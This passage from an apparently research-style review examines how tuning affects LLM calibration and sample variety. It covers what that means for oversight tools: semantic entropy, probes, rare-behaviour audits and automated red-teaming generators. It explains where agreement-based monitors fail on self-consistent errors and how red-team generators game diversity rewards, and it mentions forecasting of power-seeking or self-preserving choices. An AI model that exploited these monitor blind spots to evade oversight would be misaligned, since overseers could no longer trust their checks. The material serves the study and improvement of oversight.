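The result doesn't hold for the newer open models that researchers have tested. Proskurina and colleagues compared both kinds of confidence in three base models and their tuned versions, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Token-probability ECE rose with tuning in all nine cases, while stated-confidence ECE fell in six. But token probabilities remained the better calibrated of the two in eight of the nine tuned cases and tied in the other. These are the changes on CommonsenseQA, from base to tuned:

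| Model | Accuracy | Token ECE | Average stated confidence | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% → 83% | 0.02 → 0.13 | 27% → 39% | 0.59 → 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 57% → 69% | 0.05 → 0.15 | 48% → 92% | 0.25 → 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% → 76% | 0.08 → 0.12 | 47% → 91% | 0.24 → 0.16 |

ECE ignores whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which matters a great deal here. The base version of Qwen was right 85% of the time but stated a confidence of 27%. Tuning raised its stated confidence, bringing it closer to its accuracy. Llama went from underconfident to overconfident, and its ECE improved because the second error was smaller. In both cases, a general rise in stated confidence would look like better calibration even if the model had become no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

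The study also tested whether lost variety and worse calibration go together. For each question, the models wrote five explanations of their chosen answer. The explanations became more alike with tuning in all nine cases. On CommonsenseQA, this held even when the model chose the same answer before and after tuning and the explanations were equally long. But the change in variety didn't predict the change in calibration.

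Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are more critical of stated confidence. In their six pairs of base and tuned models, which include a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the ECE of a stated percentage ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 for base models and from 0.41 to 0.71 for tuned models with a chat template. Every tuned model had a lower ECE when its confidence was taken from its option probabilities instead.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results differ from those of Proskurina and colleagues partly because the tests differ. Proskurina and colleagues asked for the model's confidence only in the option it had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options, three of which were wrong. A model that answers 75% of questions correctly and states 75% confidence in every option it sees would have an ECE of zero in the first test. In the second, its ECE would be 0.50, because only a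 quarter of the options are right. The second test is more demanding and arguably more useful, since it exposes a model that agrees with anything.

Tian and colleagues found some of the largest gains in the leading commercial assistants. Neither of the 2026 comparisons settles whether those gains have lasted, because both rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, where the options already supply the alternatives that Tian and colleagues had to ask the models for.

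### Question format and the source of the answer

Token probabilities also work best as a measure of confidence when questions are multiple choice. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model has to see the lettered options before it chooses. In an open question, the model divides the probability of a right answer among its wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right.

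Small changes in format can undo even a base model's calibration. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, even with examples in the prompt. It did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, although it was overconfident near the extremes. The finding that base models are calibrated therefore applies to suitable formats, and a tuned model can look worse by comparison if the format suits it less.

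The confidence a model reports also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question with an answer that appeared either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn, on average by 16 percentage points when confidence was measured as the probability of the token "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The effect also appeared on open questions and in GPT-5.2, where the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

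Flattery can't explain this, because a model trying to please the user would be more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call it *ownership bias* and suggest that the model treats an answer as likely to be right because the answer seems to be its own. Some of the gap may come from slight differences in wording between the two prompts, such as whether they said "your answer".

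One remedy is to move the model's answer into a user message before asking for a confidence score. On MMLU, this lowered expected calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the confidence measure, without retraining. The improvement may come largely from lower scores overall, since the models were overconfident and anything that lowers their scores will tend to reduce the error. Even with the answer in the user's message, the models' confidence in a question's four options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, though only one option could be right.

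### Confidence after verifiable rewards

With verifiable rewards, a right answer earns the same whether the model was sure or guessing, so nothing in the reward discourages overconfidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on math problems by GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. They used no KL penalty. These are the averages over five sets of competition-style problems:

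| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 60% |
| ECE, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.263 |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.776 | 0.749 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

(The paper's summary row gives 0.248 for the second ECE and 0.796 for the first AUROC, but its results for the five sets average to the figures here.)

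The paper calls the models before RLVR "base" models and finds them badly overconfident, with an ECE above 0.3 on one pair of competitions. But Qwen3-8B and the Llama model in a further test had already been post-trained. The result therefore shows that post-trained assistants are overconfident on hard math, but not whether models with only pretraining are.

The token-based errors are also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the token probabilities in a response. For a solution of 1,000 tokens with an average probability of 0.99, that product is about 0.00004. Yet they report an average confidence on one competition of 0.88 before training and above 0.98 after, so they presumably averaged over tokens instead. A token average measures how predictable the wording is, and there is no reason it should equal the chance that the final answer is right.

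ECE fell after training because the model got more problems right, as with Llama. To isolate overconfidence, Ma and colleagues define a measure that sums the error only over bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. On token probabilities, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. A sum defined this way is part of the ECE and can't exceed it, but the reported values after training do so on every set of problems. Ma and colleagues must have used a different formula, perhaps an average over the overconfident bins alone. On stated confidence, the same measure fell.

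How well stated confidence ranks answers gives clearer evidence of harm. After RLVR, its AUROC fell on all five sets and ended close to chance, so the model's stated confidence hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The drop for token probabilities was small, and their AUROC rose on one set.

A single temperature wouldn't correct the stated confidence scores either. On the easiest set, the trained model was right 88% of the time, and its ECE implies an average stated confidence of about 98%. On the hardest set, it was right 28% of the time, and its average stated confidence was about 88%. A temperature applied to a right-or-wrong judgement can lower that confidence towards 50% but never below it. Correcting both sets would require knowing in advance how hard the problems were, which the confidence score is supposed to indicate.

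Ma and colleagues show that training can restore the signal if it rewards confidence separately from the answer. The model states its confidence after answering. Training rewards the answer tokens for being correct and the confidence tokens for being close to a target. The target is halfway between the result of this attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of eight attempts that succeeded. If six of the eight were right, the target is 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. The trained model solved 61% of the problems, about as many as with ordinary RLVR, and its ECE was 0.128. On the 2024 AIME, AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence after ordinary RLVR. Poor calibration therefore results from what developers reward and is not an unavoidable effect of better reasoning.

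For models that reason at length, the timing of the measurement also matters. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared confidence before and after reasoning and found that the training method affects which of the two is reliable. SFT makes completed reasoning traces resemble the teacher's, so the confidence scores of right and wrong traces can overlap. The model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason. A single calibration figure can miss both problems.

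### What developers report

Developers have the checkpoints that would settle many of these questions, but they rarely publish calibration figures, and the GPT-4 report remains the exception. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration.

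One proposal is to include a calibration score in every benchmark table. Calculating the score requires only the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was right, and most existing benchmarks already supply both. Calibration is harder to measure in open-ended writing, because many answers may be acceptable and there is no agreed way to define what the model is confident in.

They consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, since it doesn't measure whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The evidence on tuning suggests the opposite for anyone who can test a model before using it. With a few hundred graded questions of the right kind, they can correct confidence scores that are too high or too low, but they can't restore a ranking if the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Reporting only ECE would also have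 hidden the loss of ranking in the RLVR experiment.

Benchmarks may add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, argue that most benchmarks give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of guessing right then gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. If benchmarks deducted half a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.2 points on average, and the model would do better to abstain.

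## Oversight tools that depend on varied samples

Some overseers estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Others sample many replies to measure how often a model misbehaves, or have one model write hundreds of tests for another. Each of these methods provides less information when the samples are alike, though that isn't always a problem.

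If an auditor samples a deployed assistant 100 times to measure how often it recommends a particular brand of car, and it names that brand in 98 replies, the low variety is itself the finding. Customers will get the same recommendation, provided that the auditor used the deployed settings and realistic prompts. Low variety can mislead when the auditor treats agreement between samples as a sign that the model knows an answer, or treats 100 machine-written tests as a survey of what could go wrong. Tuning can make answers agree without adding any knowledge, and it can make tests alike without removing any faults.

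### How semantic entropy works

*Semantic entropy* measures disagreement between sampled answers in order to flag ones that a model may have made up. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, describe the steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for its answers to vary.
2. A classifier compares each new answer with one answer from each existing group. If each entails the other, the new answer joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" end up together, and "Toronto" goes elsewhere.
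3. The entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

If ten answers form groups of 5, 3 and 2, the three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32 with natural logarithms, and the entropy is 1.03 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they are right or wrong. A tool built on this score flags every question that scores above a threshold.

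SelfCheckGPT, a method related to semantic entropy, looks for sentences in an answer that other samples contradict. Both methods assume that a model's answers agree across samples when it has learned the relevant fact and differ when it hasn't. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only confabulations, the subset of made-up answers that are arbitrary and change from one sample to the next.

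The method also takes a lot of computation, since ten answers can require 45 comparisons on top of the sampling. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate the entropy with 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance, but it still can't reveal a disagreement that the samples don't contain.

### Base and tuned models compared

In theory, agreement among a base model's sampled answers should indicate how likely they are to be right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the model's confidence as the share of its answers that fall in the largest group with the same meaning. If a base model had 70% confidence on a set of questions but got only 60% of them right, making its most common answers slightly less likely would improve its predictions of text. Next-token training should therefore already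 have made that correction. This argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts an answer, how its answers are likely to be divided among the groups.

In tests of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step, which can't easily predict what answer their reasoning will reach.

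A poorly calibrated detector can still be useful if wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones. AUROC measures how reliably entropy separates the two. In the most direct comparison, *The Alignment Paradox* reports an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

That result calls for caution because it comes from an analysis of errors to which the models gave a probability of at least 0.95, and answers chosen for high confidence will tend to agree. A related agreement check on answers above that threshold scored 0.54 for a tuned Mistral model and 0.52 for a tuned Qwen model. The paper's figures also conflict. For Mistral 7B, the main results show accuracy falling from 52% to 42% with tuning, while the separate results for the two datasets imply a rise from 36% to 48%.

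*The Alignment Tax* has clearer evidence that tuned models' answers agree more, but it reports the AUROC of semantic entropy only for tuned models. Other researchers' results for tuned models are mostly better:

| Source | Tuned model | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Alignment Tax* | Qwen3 14B | TruthfulQA | 0.51 |
| *The Alignment Tax* | Mistral 7B, longer answers | TruthfulQA | 0.64 |
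| Li and colleagues | Three models, 7–8B | NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.66–0.72 |
| Li and colleagues | The same three | SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.69–0.71 |
| Li and colleagues | The same three | TriviaQA | 0.73–0.78 |

TruthfulQA is hard for detectors that rely on varied samples because a model may repeat the same misconception every time. The grading was also noisy, as the automatic judge agreed with the benchmark's own answers only 77% of the time. Random grading errors pull any detector's score towards 0.5. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the best of 16 uncertainty measures reached 0.87 on the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but adding ambiguous questions lowered the scores of all 16.

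Repeated samples from a tuned model therefore often still differ in useful ways. Tuning probably makes these differences less informative, but there is little evidence on how much, because the one direct comparison has the problems described above.

The damage also differs between models. In *The Alignment Tax*, all ten answers fell into one group for 28.5% of questions with Qwen3 14B, but for only 5.5% with Llama 3.2 3B, 1% with Mistral 7B and 0.5% with Tulu 3 8B. An overseer can measure this rate without knowing the right answers, but it depends on the set-up. For Qwen3 14B, it fell from 32% to 8% on a set of 50 questions when the limit on answer length rose from 40 to 200 tokens. Part of that fall occurred because answers were grouped by overlap in wording, and long answers overlap less.

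### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that agreement checks should miss. They drew 15 answers per question from tuned models at temperature 0.5 and called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

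The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. If every wrong answer has an entropy of zero, none can rank above a right answer, and the best possible AUROC is 0.5, from ties. Whenever some right answers vary, the score drops below 0.5 and the detector trusts the errors more than the facts. (The few reported scores slightly above 0.5 may come from separate samples.)

How much this matters depends on how many errors repeat. Li and colleagues found that a tuned Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. A detector's overall AUROC is an average over the wrong answers. On science questions, Tan and colleagues reported scores for Llama 3.1 8B of 0.88 for varying errors and 0.46 for repeated ones. With those scores, a 12% share of repeated errors would give an overall AUROC of 0.83, and a 50% share would give 0.67. Even with an overall score of 0.83,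 the detector would do no better than chance on the repeated errors.

Self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, may make up a growing share of errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues tested nine tuned models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. The study included no base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning caused the repetition.

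### Substitutes for comparing answers

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Researchers train it on answers they have already graded, and it then estimates whether a new answer is right without drawing more samples. Tan and colleagues tested probes on self-consistent errors, along with a version that adds a second language model. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, another probe reads the second model's activations, and the two scores are averaged with a chosen weight. These are the AUROCs for self-consistent errors on SciQ, the science questions, with probes trained on a different dataset:

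| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Probe plus second model | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The second model helps because different models often repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Although different assistants often produce similar ideas, comparing their answers can still reveal factual mistakes.

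Part of the gain comes from the extra knowledge encoded in the second model. For Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on the same dataset scored 0.825. Reading only Llama 3.1 70B's activations gave 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879. But even a second model with 3 billion parameters from a different family raised the score to 0.845. An overseer of the strongest available model would have to rely on smaller gains of this kind.

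*The Alignment Paradox* also reports evidence that preference tuning leaves the internal signal mostly intact. Near the last layer, a probe separated confident errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of 0.809 before ten passes of DPO and 0.804 after. The starting model had probably already been tuned, although the paper labels it "base", because the probe needed 2,000 confident errors and the Mistral base model made only 97 in the main test.

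Some probes still miss repeated errors. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations behind a single answer. This removes the compute needed for repeated sampling, but the probes are somewhat less accurate than methods that use ten times as much compute. If a model repeats an error in every training sample, the probe learns to give that error a low entropy score. To detect such errors, a probe needs training labels that record whether the answer was right. Both kinds of probe require access to the model's activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

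Token probabilities take less compute than repeated sampling. On TruthfulQA questions where all ten answers agreed, the entropy of the next-token distribution still had an AUROC of 0.60, a weak signal, according to *The Alignment Tax*. The AUROC was higher on grade-school math, at 0.72, but answer length alone scored 0.85 there.

A model's stated confidence can supplement agreement between its samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three reasoning models on psychology questions. Agreement between eight samples had an average AUROC of 0.725. Adding stated confidence raised this to 0.755 with only two samples and 0.786 with eight. The combination helped less on law questions, where one model's AUROC rose from 0.666 to 0.679 with eight samples.

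Rewording the question is another way to create disagreement. A model may give the same answer each time it sees a question but a different one when the question is reworded, which shows that its certainty depended on the wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2's base and chat models and found that changes of wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. Rewording hardly improved the base model's calibration, which was already good for single wordings, so it should be more useful for tuned models. But rewording isn't enough by itself. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), a method that varied the prompts did not consistently beat others that sampled from one prompt. Results also depended on how a method compared the meanings of the answers.

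A developer could also retrain the model so that its answers vary more when it is wrong. Li and colleagues trained models on several wordings of the same right answer to each question. The models' answers then varied in meaning as well as wording, and more so when they were wrong. With the threshold set to pass 80% of right answers, the share of wrong answers that also passed fell from 34% to 19% on NQ-Open.

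Ordinary SFT explains some of the training's benefit. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.80 with ordinary SFT and to 0.84 with the full method. But accuracy fell from 59% to 53% after training, so the better error detection isn't clearly an overall improvement.

Oversight tools can sample from the base model instead of the assistant, because agreement among the base model's samples is better calibrated. However, that agreement reflects uncertainty about the base model's own answers, and tuning may have changed the assistant's beliefs or answers. A base model's samples can also vary too much. With the Qwen3 14B base model, nearly every answer to a question formed its own group. Few studies have directly tested a base model's samples as a check on its assistant.

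### Audits for rare behaviour

The main difficulty in auditing how often a deployed model misbehaves is collecting enough samples. If a fault occurs in 1% of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 independent replies is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.87. If it occurs in 0.1% of replies, the chance is only 0.18. A 95% chance of seeing the fault takes about 300 replies at the 1% rate and 3,000 at the 0.1% rate. Yet a model that writes a million replies a day would produce the rarer fault about 1,000 times a day.

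Plain sampling gives almost no information about very rare behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the probability of a behaviour is far below 1 in n, a sample of n outputs nearly always contains no cases of it. Such a sample can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

Tuning can make a fault too rare for an audit to find reliably. Suppose it squares the odds of a bad reply, from 1:99 to about 1:9,800. The chance of seeing the fault in 200 replies drops from 87% to 2%. The fault really is about 100 times rarer in the deployed model, so an audit that finds nothing isn't misleading, but its result applies only to the settings tested. A higher temperature or a prompt without the chat template could make the fault more common again.

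#### Repeated prompts and varied prompts

When only some prompts trigger a fault, an auditor is more likely to find it by sampling one reply to each of 200 prompts than by sampling 200 replies to one prompt. Suppose a fault appears in half of the replies to 2% of prompts and never in replies to the rest, so its overall rate is 1%. An auditor who uses 200 different prompts has an 87% chance of seeing the fault. One who repeats a single random prompt 200 times has only a 2% chance, because that prompt will probably be one that never triggers it. If every prompt triggered the fault 1% of the time, the two designs would work equally well.

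Preference tuning tends to make varied prompts more valuable. In the summarisation experiments, it greatly reduced the variety of answers to a single prompt but hardly changed the variety of answers across different prompts. When a model's replies to a prompt are nearly identical, a second reply adds little, and a new prompt usually adds more.

Repetition is still useful for measuring how close a prompt comes to causing a fault. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for a few hundred prompts, then forecast the highest value among many thousands. The forecast assumes that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor.

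For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 (10⁻³) and the worst in 1,000 has 0.01 (10⁻²). The exponent has shrunk from 3 to 2, a factor of two-thirds. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.05 (an exponent of 1.33), and the worst in 100,000 has a probability of about 0.13 (an exponent of 0.89). In practice, the researchers fit the pattern to the ten highest values in the test set.

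They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. They also forecast, with an average error of 5 percentage points, how likely an assistant was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts.

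Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

Most of these experiments avoided repeated sampling. The researchers chose a specific harmful reply and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities. This method can detect a one-in-a-million chance without a million samples, but it misses harmful replies that are worded differently. In a smaller test of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew at least 100 replies to each prompt and counted those with a telltale keyword. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, but the test took far more computing.

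The forecasts apply only to the kind of prompts tested. In the misuse experiments, one model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance from the same instruction. If that model rarely writes a certain kind of request, extrapolating from its prompts will not reveal what responses such requests would get. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study changes in the kinds of prompts or how users adapt to the model's replies.

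*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, breaking each into a chain of more likely steps. A chance of one in a billion is the product of nine chances of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate by sampling. The paper also proposes a way to score these estimates, since a low estimate can hide a real failure and a high one wastes auditors' time. So far the method estimates only the probability that a chosen token will be the model's most likely next one, which is much simpler than auditing whole replies.

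### Tests written by models

Developers often use one model to write tests for another, which is called automated red teaming. These tests need to be varied to find different faults. Suppose a model has ten faults, and each test reveals exactly one. Generator A targets one fault 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Generator B targets all ten equally often. Every test from either generator succeeds, but after 20 tests A has found 2.6 faults on average and B has found 8.8. If developers then fixed the fault A targets most, A's tests would make the model look much safer than it is.

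Training a test generator for success pushes it towards repeating tests that work. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning rewards a test for working even if the generator has written it before, so the reward doesn't encourage new tests. A stronger KL penalty made the tests more varied but much less effective. The paper instead adds a reward for novelty, which shrinks as the generator repeats itself.

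A generator can earn rewards for diversity without finding anything new. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the researchers found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to make tests look different. They added a length penalty, and they multiplied the separate rewards so that a high score on one couldn't make up for a low score on another.

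*PIPETTE* (2026) reports a similar problem with strategies. The generators earned their diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, and their coverage of unseen attacks stopped improving during training. The paper proposes keeping a running record of the strategies already tried and rewarding tests that the record covers poorly. Coverage of unseen attacks is also a better measure than variety of wording, because rewording an old test doesn't increase coverage.

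Novelty rewards seem to help when training doesn't collapse. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a reward for tests whose embeddings differ from those of a reference set. The success rate fell slightly on the kinds of task used in training but rose on new ones, as one would expect from a generator with a wider range. But training collapsed with some settings, including those that had worked best without the extra reward, and the researchers couldn't explain why. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the distribution of tests alongside their success rate, which would expose a generator like A.

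An overseer can also vary the instructions instead of retraining the generator. Asking a tuned model to divide its tests among topics in fixed proportions may not work, because tuned models sample poorly even from distributions they can describe. Jang and colleagues traced this to instruction tuning rather than to further training in general. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra non-instruction tokens matched the requested distributions slightly better than the original base model, with an average distance of 0.17 instead of 0.20. A program can instead draw the topic at random and pass it to the generator, which corrects the balance between topics but doesn't prevent repetition within them.

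A base model should write less repetitive tests than a tuned model, but many of them may be unusable, so a tuned model or a person would have to filter them. Separating generation from filtering in this way preserved variety in simulated speakers, though there is little direct evidence on test writing. Using several assistants is easier, but different assistants tend to produce similar ideas, so five may cover much less than five times as much as one.

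The choice of generator also depends on cost. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether an expensive model or a larger number of prompts from a cheaper one would produce the most effective prompt. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice, and 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. The comparison covers only the most effective prompt, so it can't show which generator finds more kinds of fault.
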